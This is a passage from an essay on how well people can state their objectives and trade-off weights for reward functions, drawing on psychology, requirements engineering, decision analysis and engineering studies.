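If people miss objectives because they search their memories badly, a good prompt should help them recall some. Bond and colleagues had 94 students list their objectives for choosing a poster, showed them a master list, and asked why they had missed so many. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% described thinking too narrowly, such as focusing on only a few aspects of the poster. Another 36% described not giving it enough thought.

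Only 6% said that they couldn't put their objectives into words. This is some evidence against the view that goals go unstated mainly because they are tacit. But choosing a poster is very different from engineering, and people's explanations of their own lapses aren't very reliable.

Bond and colleagues also looked for narrow thinking in the 2008 data. They sorted each master list into four groups of similar objectives, then ranked the groups for each person by how many objectives that person had listed from each. In Study 1, people had listed an average of 2.60 objectives from their top-ranked group and 0.58 from their lowest. The researchers took this gap as strong evidence that people get stuck thinking about a few groups of objectives.

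However, ordering the groups this way produces a gap even if people think of objectives at random. Suppose someone has 14 relevant objectives, spread about evenly over four groups, and lists 6 of them at random. On average, the group with the most listed objectives will have 2.5 and the group with the fewest will have 0.6. Chance could therefore explain nearly all of the gap in Study 1.

The evidence for shallow thinking is better. In an experiment from the 2010 paper, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship. Each then received one of six prompts at random:

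- A simple request to review the list and add anything missing produced 0.55 more objectives, and 80% of the students added nothing.
- A message that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives, and that most can find more with a little thought, produced 2.8.
- The same message with a request for at least three, six or nine more produced 3.1, 3.9 and 4.9.
- The message with four category headings produced 3.6, which was not reliably more than the message alone.

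Students rated the added objectives about as important as their original ones (7.2 and 7.3 out of 9), so the higher targets don't seem to have made them pad their lists. A client who reads through an engineer's list and asks "anything else?" is using the weakest of these prompts.

Giving people examples did not help them list their objectives and may have made them miss more. In another experiment, some students received four sample objectives for choosing an MBA programme, three of them about reputation or rankings. These students missed 10.8 objectives on average, compared with 7.9 for students who started from a blank page. Students who started with category headings wrote longer lists but also missed 7.9.

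Even with the successful prompts, people missed many of their objectives. When 20 doctoral students listed their objectives for a dissertation topic and then added more under category headings, they still missed about 43% of the objectives they later ticked on a master list.

*Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning* (Haag, Zürcher and Lienert, 2019) found much the same thing in an engineering setting. Unaided, 71 people with a stake in five decisions about wastewater systems in Switzerland named an average of 3.3 objectives. Neither category headings nor asking them to take another point of view increased this substantially. With a master list, they arrived at 12.

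The worry about easy agreement applies to those 12 as well. But Haag and colleagues also found that other people can supply objectives without anyone ticking boxes. Each decision had 30 to 38 distinct objectives in total, and five to nine participants were enough to produce them all.

### Requirements that nobody mentions

Engineers often have to list what someone else wants. In requirements engineering, which works out what a system must do before anyone builds it, an analyst interviews the customers and users. *Unknown Knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) gives four reasons why a customer may know something that the analyst never hears. The customer may hide it to gain an advantage, may not realise that it is useful, may try to explain it and fail, or may not know that they know it. A checklist should help a customer who didn't think a fact was worth mentioning, but it won't help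 much if the customer is hiding the fact or can't explain it.

Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013) point out in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* that tacit knowledge lets people leave things unsaid, provided they share an understanding of those things. One pump engineer needn't tell another that a spanner has to reach the bolts, but a reward function has to include that requirement.

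In *Requirements Elicitation*, Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013) reviewed the main ways of eliciting tacit knowledge. They thought open-ended interview questions could uncover it and watching people at work might do so by luck, but they saw limited potential in workshops and prototypes. These judgements come from a survey of the field, not from measured success rates. Their low opinion of prototypes is surprising, given that Gillette's extra-sharp blades revealed an unspoken objective, resistance to corrosion.

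Misunderstandings can help too. *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) summarises work by Alessio Ferrari and colleagues as showing that ambiguity in requirements interviews often causes errors but sometimes uncovers tacit knowledge. For example, a client might ask for a pump that is "easy to get at". If the analyst asks who needs to get at it, the client may remember that the night cleaner has to reset it.

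Korn and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, conduct 33 interviews with people playing customers, such as the manager of three ski resorts. It drew out up to 73.7% of the requirements and made about as many mistakes as human interviewers do. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, found that GPT-4o, when guided by a list of common interviewer mistakes, wrote better follow-up questions than humans did.

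*ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can draw out website requirements from a client that forgets nothing. Annotators took full descriptions of 101 websites and wrote vaguer versions that left out 632 details. Another language model played the client, with access to every missing detail and instructions to reveal one only if the interviewer asked about it. Of the seven models that took turns as the interviewer, the best drew out 32% of the details, and none got above about 1% on visual style. Since the client had every detail available, the interviewers missed details mainly because they didn't ask about them. Most stopped after 4 to 11 turns, although GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 and still found only 13%.

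In *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) then gave GPT-5.1 a checklist of topics, which a model had compiled from descriptions of other websites. With the checklist, it found 41% of the details, up from 13%. The share reached 69% when the system also ranked the topics by relevance and dropped those the client ruled out. The full system found 55% of the style details.

The checklist had an advantage, because its main headings (interaction, content and style) were the same three categories that the annotators had used to sort the missing details. Newer models may also ask better questions without a checklist. Still, the checklist helped an interviewer who had forgotten nothing, which suggests that poor questioning causes some of the omissions that seem to come from a client's poor memory.

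Sometimes experts don't agree on what belongs on the list. For *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare* (2020), researchers held workshops with experts, followed by a questionnaire, to learn which errors and patterns of behaviour their software should look for in people's data. The experts reached only limited consensus, and the resulting model was partial.

### Steps that experts leave out

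Some of the highest omission rates come from studies that use cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods in which a researcher takes an expert through a task and asks about each decision. In 2014 Maura Sullivan, Richard Clark and colleagues used it to study how surgeons teach an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They filmed three surgeons teaching the operation and compared what they said with a fuller list of steps built from interviews with several surgeons. The three surgeons left out about half of the actions and 73% of the decisions, of which the list contained only five. In interviews, the same surgeons described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% after probing.

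The surgeons' goal was clearly to get air into the patient. They left out part of the procedure, like the balancing that Polanyi's cyclist can't explain. This doesn't prove that experts can't say what they want.

Goals and procedures overlap somewhat. A surgeon who gives up on passing a tube through the mouth and cuts into the neck is trading one risk against another, and a reward function would need to specify how to weigh those risks. Experts are usually thought to leave out steps because they have practised until they no longer notice them. The same could be true of a designer who has judged thousands of brackets and no longer notices checking that a spanner will fit, but a study of surgical teaching doesn't test this.

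### What prompting can repair

Many of the omissions in these studies seem to come from poor recall or poor questioning, and the right prompt corrects a good part of them. But a master list contains only objectives that somebody has put into words, so the studies can't count an objective that nobody can express. The student who loved his sugar bowl would probably have ticked "fits the hand" and "has a tight lid", and Bond and colleagues' method would have scored his list as complete, even if Schön was right that neither was the real reason he loved it.

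Somebody also has to write the master list, which is fairly easy for internships because so many students choose one every year. Engineers working on a familiar product can borrow from old specifications, safety standards and customer complaints, so a checklist should include most of the objectives they forget. They have less to borrow from when the product is a new kind. Some objectives also come up only when a particular design threatens them. For example, the train designer discovered one after learning where the toilets emptied.

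## Saying how much each objective matters

Once a designer has listed mass, cost and fatigue life as objectives, someone still has to say whether saving a kilogram is worth $10 or $40. A colleague can spot a missing objective more easily than one given the wrong weight. Designers who state a weight are partly reporting how they judge brackets, and one school of psychology holds that people are bad at reporting how they make judgments.

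### The case against self-reports

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known argument for this view. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which pair was the best quality. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, yet nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position had affected them, nearly all denied it.

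Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by asking themselves what would plausibly make someone like a pair of stockings, without looking inward. If so, outsiders should answer just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read a long job application. The researchers varied five facts in it, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant and said how much each fact had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the application, guessed how such facts would influence their own judgment.

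When the readers rated the applicant's intelligence, their reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects of the five facts (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). The outsiders' guesses had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for the readers' reports was −0.31 for how much they liked the applicant, 0.14 for how sympathetic she seemed, and 0.11 for how flexible she seemed. The outsiders did about equally badly on those three.

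These correlations compare group averages over only five facts. They suggest that the readers as a group misjudged what had swayed them, but they can't show whether any one reader knew what had swayed her. Nisbett and Wilson also say they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, offer a fairly innocent explanation for the stockings result. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and switches to each new pair if it seems no worse than the last. If all four pairs are identical, the shopper will choose the rightmost one. The shopper is judging quality, and position only sets the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday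 and takes the one they saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper, similarly argues that researchers confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection.

This defence shows that the shoppers may have known how they were choosing. They were still wrong about the stockings, because they said they preferred one of four identical pairs for its quality.

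### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

In a Swedish study, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which face was more attractive. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, an independent group had judged the two faces equally attractive. The experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs, so that people saw the one they had turned down. Johansson and colleagues report that participants missed conspicuous swaps and then gave reasons for choosing a face they had not chosen. Psychologists now call this choice blindness.

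Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found the same effect with jam and tea. People picked the one they preferred. The experimenters then switched the contents of the containers, and people tasted or smelled their choice again and explained it. They noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

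If people can explain why they prefer the jam they rejected, their explanations are poor evidence of what drove the original choice. That supports Schön's suspicion about the student and the sugar bowl. But these experiments didn't measure weights. Someone could know exactly how much they value sweetness and still fail to notice that an experimenter had switched the jars, especially if they had no reason to expect a trick. When two options are nearly equal, as the faces were, a good reward function would give them nearly equal scores, so someone who accepts the wrong one still gets an option they value almost as much.

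Nisbett and Wilson were more hopeful about people with training. They expected car mechanics to be reasonably accurate about the weights they give to different signs when deciding whether a car has ignition or carburettor trouble. Mechanics learn explicit rules for this, so Nisbett and Wilson would not count their accuracy as introspection. That distinction doesn't matter to someone who needs a reward function, because a correct weight is just as useful if it comes from a textbook. Textbooks cover some weights better than others, though. A course on fatigue can teach an engineer how much a sharp corner shortens a bracket's life, but not how much the customer would pay for an extra year of it.

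### Fitting weights to an expert's decisions

Psychologists had already begun to test weights directly, with a method called judgement analysis or policy capturing. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, trace it to a 1955 paper by Hammond, an American psychologist. Their example is a study in which 81 British judges each made bail decisions in 41 invented cases. Nine facts varied from case to case, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's ties to the community. The judges then ranked the facts by how important they had been. Seven cases appeared twice to check whether the judges were consistent, and the researchers left another seven out when fitting the weights so that they could test the weights on them.

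The usual way to fit the weights is linear regression. Suppose a designer scores 40 brackets from 0 to 100. The researcher looks for the numbers b0 to b3 in

score = b0 + b1·mass + b2·cost + b3·life + error

that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. If brackets that cost and last the same tend to lose 4 points for each extra 0.1 kg, then b1 will come out near −40 points per kilogram. Regression makes this kind of comparison across all the brackets at once, even if no two of them match exactly. To compare kilograms with dollars, researchers usually multiply each b by how widely its attribute varied in the sample. The results are known as beta weights.

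Formulas like this can predict experts' judgements well. In one of Hammond's early examples, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from inkblot tests. A formula fitted to each clinician's judgements of half the patients predicted that clinician's judgements of the other half, with a median correlation of 0.85. But the clinicians could not accurately state the weights they had used.

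Later studies mostly agreed. In 1972, Paul Slovic and colleagues compared the stated and fitted weights of 13 professional stockbrokers and found a correlation of only 0.34. The brokers had eight indicators, each of which was the most important according to at least one broker. Experts in these studies tended to overstate the importance of minor factors and understate that of major ones. They also tended to say they used many factors, but the fitted formulas needed only about three on average.

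Nisbett and Wilson read the same literature but were struck that almost every study found at least some match between stated and fitted weights. Apart from one other line of research, this was nearly the only evidence they had found that people could accurately report what influenced them.

### Problems with the early comparisons

Stated and fitted weights can differ because the expert described the judgement badly or because the statistician did. In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) used a formula that estimated each university applicant's chance of an offer from seven facts about them. When he analysed the formula's estimates in the same way as people's judgements, the regression detected only five of the seven facts. By the usual standard, a person who used all seven and accurately said so would have been judged to overestimate how many they used.

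Newell and Shanks list several other faults. The experts stated their weights only once, sometimes after hundreds of judgements, while the fitted weights drew on every judgement. The word "importance" was also ambiguous. A doctor who rates blood pressure as very important may mean that it is very informative about the disease, not that it influenced the decisions in the study.

Artificial cases caused a subtler problem. Overweight patients often have high blood pressure, so a doctor can look at either and reach much the same conclusion. Researchers remove this correlation from artificial cases because regression can't separate the effects of two facts that always go together. If the doctor still relies on body weight in some cases and blood pressure in others, the regression gives each a moderate weight, while the doctor truthfully says that both matter a lot. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty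 found that stated and fitted weights agreed better when the cases kept their natural correlations. The same problem could easily arise in engineering, since a heavier steel bracket also uses more steel and so costs more.

Some experts don't decide by weighting each objective and adding up the results. When Rakow and his colleagues asked mental health practitioners which description fitted their own decisions about incoming patients, many chose descriptions that were more like a series of checks than a tally of pros and cons. An engineer might likewise reject every bracket that would crack within ten years and then take the cheapest of the rest. That engineer has no rate for trading dollars against years of service, so if a researcher asks for one, any number the engineer gives will look like poor self-knowledge.

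Better questions can produce more accurate descriptions. Newell and Shanks cite a study that used structured interviews to find out how 19 flight instructors made their judgements. For 12 of them, the description from the interview predicted the instructor's judgements better than the fitted weights did.

Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that Newell and Shanks had understated the case for unconscious influences. They accepted that many tests of awareness are poor, and added that researchers who hope to find unconscious influences have an incentive to ask insensitive questions. But they argued that reporting is only one of many mental processes and has access to only some of the others. We should therefore expect some mismatch between what people report and what influences them, however good the questions are. This seems right, but it leaves the size of the mismatch unknown, and an error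 of 10% in a designer's stated weights is much less serious than an error of a factor of four.

### Picking out one's own weights

Reilly and Doherty also showed people several sets of weights and asked which set was theirs. People did much better at this than at writing the weights down. Harries and colleagues (2000) gave the same test to 32 British family doctors in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*. The doctors had earlier decided whether to prescribe drugs, such as cholesterol-lowering ones, to 130 invented patients, each described by 13 facts. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they prescribed.

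The doctors' own charts were among the three 48% of the time, against 25% by chance. That is about what would happen if 31% of the doctors knew their own chart and the rest guessed. They did about as well, at 50%, with charts of the weights they had stated themselves. After ten months they probably weren't remembering particular numbers, so they seem to have had some sense of how they prescribed.

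Like the witnesses who used the British police slide file, the doctors could recognise something they struggled to describe. Recognition alone doesn't supply a reward function, because somebody has to produce the charts first. In Reilly and Doherty's studies, the fitted weights predicted nearly everyone's new judgements better than the stated weights did, so the experts knew something about their own judgements that they had not managed to put into numbers.

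### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, repeated the comparison with better methods and got a much more encouraging result. In the first two studies, people made 100 choices, each between two rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and people had to wait seven seconds before answering. In another study, the options were real films, with ratings for qualities such as plot and dialogue, and at the end people had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen.

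Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute, on a 100-point scale from not at all to "It completely determined my choices". They also ticked the attributes they had cared about and named the one they had used most. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it.

Morris and colleagues allowed for people who give each attribute its own weight, people who count several attributes equally, and people who look at only one. In each case, a person might consider how much bigger one home is than the other, or only which is bigger, which makes six possible methods. The researchers fitted all six to each person's choices, using the same kind of exponential formula as in the paper-towel study, and favored a more flexible method only if it fitted better by enough to justify the extra flexibility. They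 first tried the procedure on simulated people, and it recovered the weights almost perfectly and the method in more than 80% of cases. Rakow's formula would have been more trustworthy if it had been tested this way. Only 40% of the real participants weighed and added in the textbook way.

| | Homes (same choices for everyone) | Homes (new choices for each person) | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
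| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average error per weight, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| People who named the right method | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which made the task much easier because they could get a perfect correlation by naming that attribute. Only 15% of the people choosing films used just one, which may partly explain why their correlations were lower. But the correlations fell only slightly when the researchers left out everyone who used a single attribute. People described their method less accurately than their weights, though they were still right more often than the one time in six expected from guessing.

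The researchers also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders. Several hundred observers each watched all 100 choices of one earlier participant, then reported that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants' own. Observers with backgrounds similar to the participant's did no better than others. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation for the gap, but they don't claim to have proved it, since people might know things about themselves that no observer could see in the choices.

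For writing reward functions, it hardly matters whether the advantage comes from introspection or from memory. A person who had watched every choice, and had money riding on the answer, still knew less about the weights than the chooser could say in a few minutes. (Researchers have since given language models a version of the same test.)

Specialists did not expect this. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 on average. Only three people predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. Their pessimism may come from the older studies, whose methods understated people's accuracy.

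People's accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured reliably predicted it. People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others, nor were people with more experience of choosing homes or films. An engineer's confidence in a set of weights may therefore be a poor guide to whether the weights are right.

### From homes to brackets

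People in the study had a much easier task than designers would. The researchers supplied the nine attributes, and the table contained everything that could affect the choice. A designer who judges a chair by its proportions may not have a name for what they are responding to, and Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of how attributes affect their choices when nobody has laid those attributes out explicitly. The choices were also everyday and low-stakes, and people described them just after making them, whereas someone writing a reward function has to describe future choices, possibly between designs that nobody has thought of yet.

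A high correlation also doesn't show that people can state their exchange rates accurately, because weights can correlate well and still give the wrong rates. Suppose a designer's fitted weights are 0.9 for mass, 0.3 for cost and zero for seven other attributes, and the designer reports 0.9, 0.6 and seven zeros. The correlation is 0.96 and the average error is only 0.03, which is far better than the typical participant managed. But the designer has doubled the weight of cost relative to mass. If a kilogram was really worth $40, the stated weights would imply $20. That error would change the choice of bracket in the example from the start, which depends on whether a kilogram is worth more than $27.50.

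A correlation like this mostly reflects whether people know which attributes don't matter. Morris and colleagues checked for this by looking only at the three attributes each person weighted most heavily. The average correlations were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes but 0.42 for films. These figures are rough because there are only three points per person, but they suggest that people choosing films knew which qualities they cared about better than they knew the relative importance of those qualities.

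### Why importance depends on the range

Part of the difficulty is that a question like "How important is cost compared with mass?" has no answer until someone specifies an amount of each. Few people would call a penny more important than a kilogram, or a gram more important than £1,000.

Decision analysts deal with this by scoring each attribute from 0 to 1 over a stated range, then multiplying by weights that add up to 1:

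V = w1·v1(x1) + w2·v2(x2) + ... + wn·vn(xn)

Here v1 is 0 at the worst level of the first attribute and 1 at its best, so the weight w1 is the value of going from worst to best. If that range changes, the weight has to change too.

Swing weighting is a way of asking for weights that makes the range explicit. Take a cordless drill that could cost between £10 and £50 to make and weigh between 2.0 and 2.4 kg. The analyst asks the designer to imagine the worst drill, at £50 and 2.4 kg, and to choose one attribute to improve from worst to best. Suppose the designer chooses cost. The swing from £50 to £10 gets 100 points, and the designer then says how much the swing from 2.4 to 2.0 kg is worth on the same scale. If the answer is 25, the weights are

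- cost: 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80
- mass: 25 / (100 + 25) = 0.20

Now suppose the team considers a bigger battery, so that mass could be anything from 2.0 to 4.0 kg. The designer's preferences haven't changed, and each kilogram matters as much as before. But the swing in mass is now five times as large, so it is worth 125 points, and the weights become

- cost: 100 / (100 + 125) = 0.44
- mass: 125 / (100 + 125) = 0.56

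The weight on mass has gone from a quarter of the weight on cost to more than the weight on cost, although the designer would still pay £25 to save a kilogram. A designer who thinks of cost as "80% of what matters" and keeps the old weights on the new range would pay only £5 to save a kilogram. That designer would choose a 3 kg drill that costs £25 over a 2 kg drill that costs £40, even though the lighter drill saves a kilogram for £15, which is less than the £25 the designer is willing to pay.

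Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjusted their weights too little when the range of an attribute changed. In 1995, Gregory Fischer compared ways of asking for weights and found that plain ratings of importance changed least with the range. Swing weights changed more, and weights from questions about direct trades, such as how much money a person would give up for a kilogram, changed most.

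The same confusion may explain some of the poor results in judgement analysis. Beta weights depend on how widely each attribute varied among the cases. A stockbroker who said that earnings mattered most in general could have been right and still disagreed with the beta weights, if earnings varied little among the stocks in the study. The participants in Morris and colleagues' studies had an advantage because they saw the range of every attribute many times before anyone asked them for weights.

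Weights also depend on how finely the list divides the objectives. In 1988, Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found that people gave an objective more total weight when the list split it into several attributes. Suppose the drill designer divides 100 points equally between cost and mass over the wider ranges, which makes a kilogram worth £20. An analyst then replaces "cost" with "cost of parts" and "cost of assembly", each with a range of £20. The drill hasn't changed, so the two cost attributes should get 25 points each. If the designer instead gives 30 points to parts, 30 to assembly and 40 to mass, a kilogram is now worth only about £13.

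This is a problem for anyone who follows the advice to prompt for more objectives. Category headings and checklists add items unevenly, and the part of the list that someone has thought about most will tend to get too much weight. One remedy is to ask people for trades between particular drills and check that the weights agree with their answers. Another is to compare the broad objectives first and then divide up each one's weight, but people find it hard to picture the range of something as broad as "cost" or "quality".

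### Two years at an engineering consultancy

Woodward-Clyde Consultants tried the second approach. In the early 1970s it was a holding company for firms that worked on projects such as earth dams, nuclear power plants and the Trans-Alaska pipeline. Its chairman appointed a committee in 1972 to write a long-range plan with quantified objectives. The committee split the weight equally between financial growth and growth in professional capabilities, then kept dividing each half until it had weights for 12 attributes. Retained earnings, for example, got a weight of 0.12 and the range of services got 0.15.

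Keeney, who later studied the executives at Seagate, worked on the next version with Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the firms. The committee members were senior professionals in an engineering business, describing their own company's goals, but the first fault listed in Keeney (1975), *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, is that they set their weights without explicitly considering the ranges. Retained earnings, for example, ran from 0 to 8% of fees. If value rises evenly over that range, a weight of 0.12 makes each percentage point worth 0.015. If the table had used a range of 0 to 4% with the same weight, each point would have been worth twice as much, without anyone deciding that it should be.

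Keeney and Nair also had to check whether separate weights made sense. They asked whether the trade-off between two attributes stayed the same whatever the levels of the others, a condition called preferential independence. For a bracket, it would mean the dollars a designer will pay to save a kilogram don't depend on how long the bracket lasts. The condition seemed reasonable for most pairs. Where it didn't, the committee sometimes found a fault in its list of attributes. For instance, it dropped "ability to attract shareholders' investment" after deciding that retained earnings and pay already covered it.

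One of the committee's targets did not survive a closer look. The committee had measured formal training by giving each professional 1 point for a bachelor's degree, 2 for a master's and 3 for a doctorate, and had set the ideal average at 2.25. Keeney and Nair worked out what that implied. If a quarter of the staff had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need doctorates:

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.50 × 3 = 2.25

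On reflection, this seemed too high. They drew up a table of the mixes of degrees that would produce each average, so that executives could choose the best mix for each average and then compare those mixes. An engineer can readily say whether half of the staff should have doctorates, but would find it hard to judge an average of 2.25.

The final version, which had ten attributes, was a utility function, so unlike the 1972 formula it could also rank policies with uncertain results. Keeney and Nair began with Nair's preferences, and Nair then questioned other members of the committee. Keeney writes that many executives at the company eventually had such functions. The company built them to help executives see where they disagreed and by how much, and come up with better policies, rather than to make one particular decision.

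The case is encouraging but incomplete evidence that people can state their weights. The executives produced explicit trade-offs among ten objectives as different as pay and professional training, and the committee and the board had thought even the faulty 1972 version a big improvement on informal statements of their goals. But their approval is weaker evidence than correct predictions of their choices would be. The work also ran from 1972 to 1974 and needed a specialist to ask the questions, far more effort than most engineers could put into stating the weights for a bracket.

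## Turning expert judgement into measures and formulas

The executives at Woodward-Clyde could argue about the weight on retained earnings because their accountants already measured them. An engineer who wants a road to look attractive or an aircraft to handle well has no such measure to start from. Someone has to find measurable attributes that track the expert's judgement, and then a formula to combine them.

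### Highway engineers against their own formulas

*The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1984) compared experts' judgement with formulas that the same experts wrote. Twenty-one highway engineers, who each gave about 20 hours to the project, assessed 40 stretches of two-lane country road in Colorado for attractiveness, safety and traffic capacity.

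The engineers judged the roads in three ways, at least a week apart. First they watched a film strip of each road and rated it from 1 to 10. Later they judged the roads from bar graphs of features such as lane width and curves per mile. Finally, the researchers gave them a calculator, some paper and the names of the same features, and asked for formulas that would work on any two-lane country road. Most of the engineers had little or no help with this and took 51 minutes on average.

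Hammond and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between an engineer's answers and the correct ones.

| | Aesthetics | Safety | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the correct answers | Ratings by 91 members of the public | Accident rates over seven years | A standard highway manual |
| Features in the bar graphs | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Engineers whose formula did worse than their film-strip or bar-graph judgements | 3 of 21 | 11 of 21 | 11 of 20 |
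| The same, with slips and inconsistency removed | 14 of 21 | 12 of 21 | 12 of 20 |

Some formulas failed because of slips. One engineer meant to give the less important safety features a weight of 0.08 but wrote 0.8, so they dominated the result. His predictions correlated only 0.07 with the accident rates. Another put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula and got a correlation of −0.57. When the researchers corrected this and a smaller mistake, the correlation rose to 0.88, moving him from the worst score on the task to the best. A mistake like these affects a formula's predictions for all 40 roads, whereas misjudging one road by eye need not affect the other 39.

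Slips don't explain all the failures, though. To separate what an engineer knew from how well he applied it, Hammond and colleagues used an equation that, without a small extra term, says

accuracy = G × Re × Rs

Re is how well a weighted sum of the features can predict the correct answers. Rs is how well a weighted sum can predict the engineer's own judgements, so it measures his consistency. G is how closely the two sums agree, which represents his knowledge. If G and Re are both 0.9 and the engineer is a little inconsistent, with an Rs of 0.8, his accuracy will be about 0.65. If he then writes the same policy down as a formula and applies it without error, Rs becomes 1 and his accuracy rises to 0.81, even though he knows no more about roads than before.

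The last row of the table compares knowledge alone, by correcting the mistakes in the formulas and treating the engineers' judgements as if they had been perfectly consistent. Judgement still beat the formula for more than half of the engineers on every task. The journal version, *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (Hammond, Hamm and colleagues, 1987), concluded that intuitive and mixed judgement "frequently outperformed" analysis.

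These counts make the formulas look worse than they were, because a formula counted as beaten if either of the other two methods did better. If all three methods were equally accurate, the formula would come first by chance for only a third of the engineers, and about 14 of the 21 would do better by eye or from the graphs. The actual number was slightly lower than that for safety and capacity, and much lower for aesthetics. In Hammond and colleagues' own analysis of the rankings, formulas also tended to come first, bar graphs second and film strips last.

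With slips and inconsistency removed, the counts are close to what chance would produce. The simplest explanation is that the engineers put about as much knowledge into their formulas as they used when looking at the roads. The formulas gained accuracy from being consistent and lost some of it through careless mistakes. The study refutes the idea that analysis always beats intuition, but it gives little reason to think experts' formulas leave out most of what they know.

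### Why the aesthetics formulas worked

For aesthetics, 18 of the 21 engineers were most accurate with their formulas, whose results had an average correlation of 0.91 with the public's ratings. Hammond and colleagues had expected the film strips to work best, since engineers have no established method for calculating beauty. One engineer said his confidence in this task would be "zero".

The engineers had never tried anything like this before and knew no better method than adding up the factors, so fifteen of them wrote a weighted sum, compared with four on each of the other tasks. A weighted sum happened to predict the public's ratings almost perfectly. The features also tended to go together, with an average correlation of 0.56, so an engineer who put too much weight on vegetation and too little on colour would still have ranked the roads in much the same order.

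The engineers also had a lot of help with the measures, because the numbers for each road's aesthetic features were ratings from 14 of the members of the public who had watched the film strips. Nobody had turned "colour" into something a surveyor could measure with an instrument. The formulas combined ratings of a road's features to predict people's judgement of the whole road. This is useful, but a computer designing a new road would have no ratings to put into them.

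The other two tasks provide less evidence about whether people can describe goals. Everyone presumably wanted fewer accidents, and the engineers had to work out which roads had more of them. An engineer who overrates the danger of narrow lanes is wrong about roads, not about what he wants. The capacity task had even less to do with goals, because the correct answer came from a manual. The aesthetics task came closest, but even there the engineers were predicting other people's taste. If an engineer had loved a road that the public found dull, an accurate description of his own standard would have lowered his score.

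Three of the engineers got far more help with their formulas. They filled in a series of forms in which they chose a scale for the answer, grouped overlapping features, and decided whether to average each group, multiply its members or use a table. They took an average of 2 hours and 40 minutes and were not significantly more accurate than the others. Three people are too few to show that such guidance is useless, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more elaborate procedure produces a better formula.

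*Coherence and Correspondence in Engineering Design Evaluations* (Evans, Katsikopoulos and Foster, 2009) applied Hammond's ideas to engineering design. On the day of a robot contest at MIT, 49 students looked at pairs of robots built by their classmates and predicted which would win. Before each prediction they answered two other questions. They predicted better after questions that encouraged intuition, such as which robot was more elegant, than after analytical ones, such as which had more parts. The instructors were evenly split over which kind of question would help more.

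However, the correct answers in this study came from a ranking by designers and professors, because contest scores varied too much (one robot earned 282 points in one round and none in the next). Students who relied on their impressions may therefore have matched the experts' impressions, not necessarily the robots' real performance. The final question was also worded slightly differently after the two kinds of prompt. These problems make the study fairly weak evidence that intuition beats analysis in design.

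### What pilots meant by "handles well"

Aircraft engineers worked on a harder problem for much longer. In *Journey in Aeronautical Research*, a memoir of his work at the US government's aeronautical laboratory at Langley, Phillips (1998) defines flying qualities as the stability and control features that affect how safe and easy an aircraft is to fly. A stable aircraft tends to return to steady flight after a gust disturbs it. G. H. Bryan had worked out the theory of stability in England by 1904, but the calculations were so tedious that designers rarely used them. Some early designers who aimed for stability found that it conflicted with good handling, and nobody could tell them how to balance the two.

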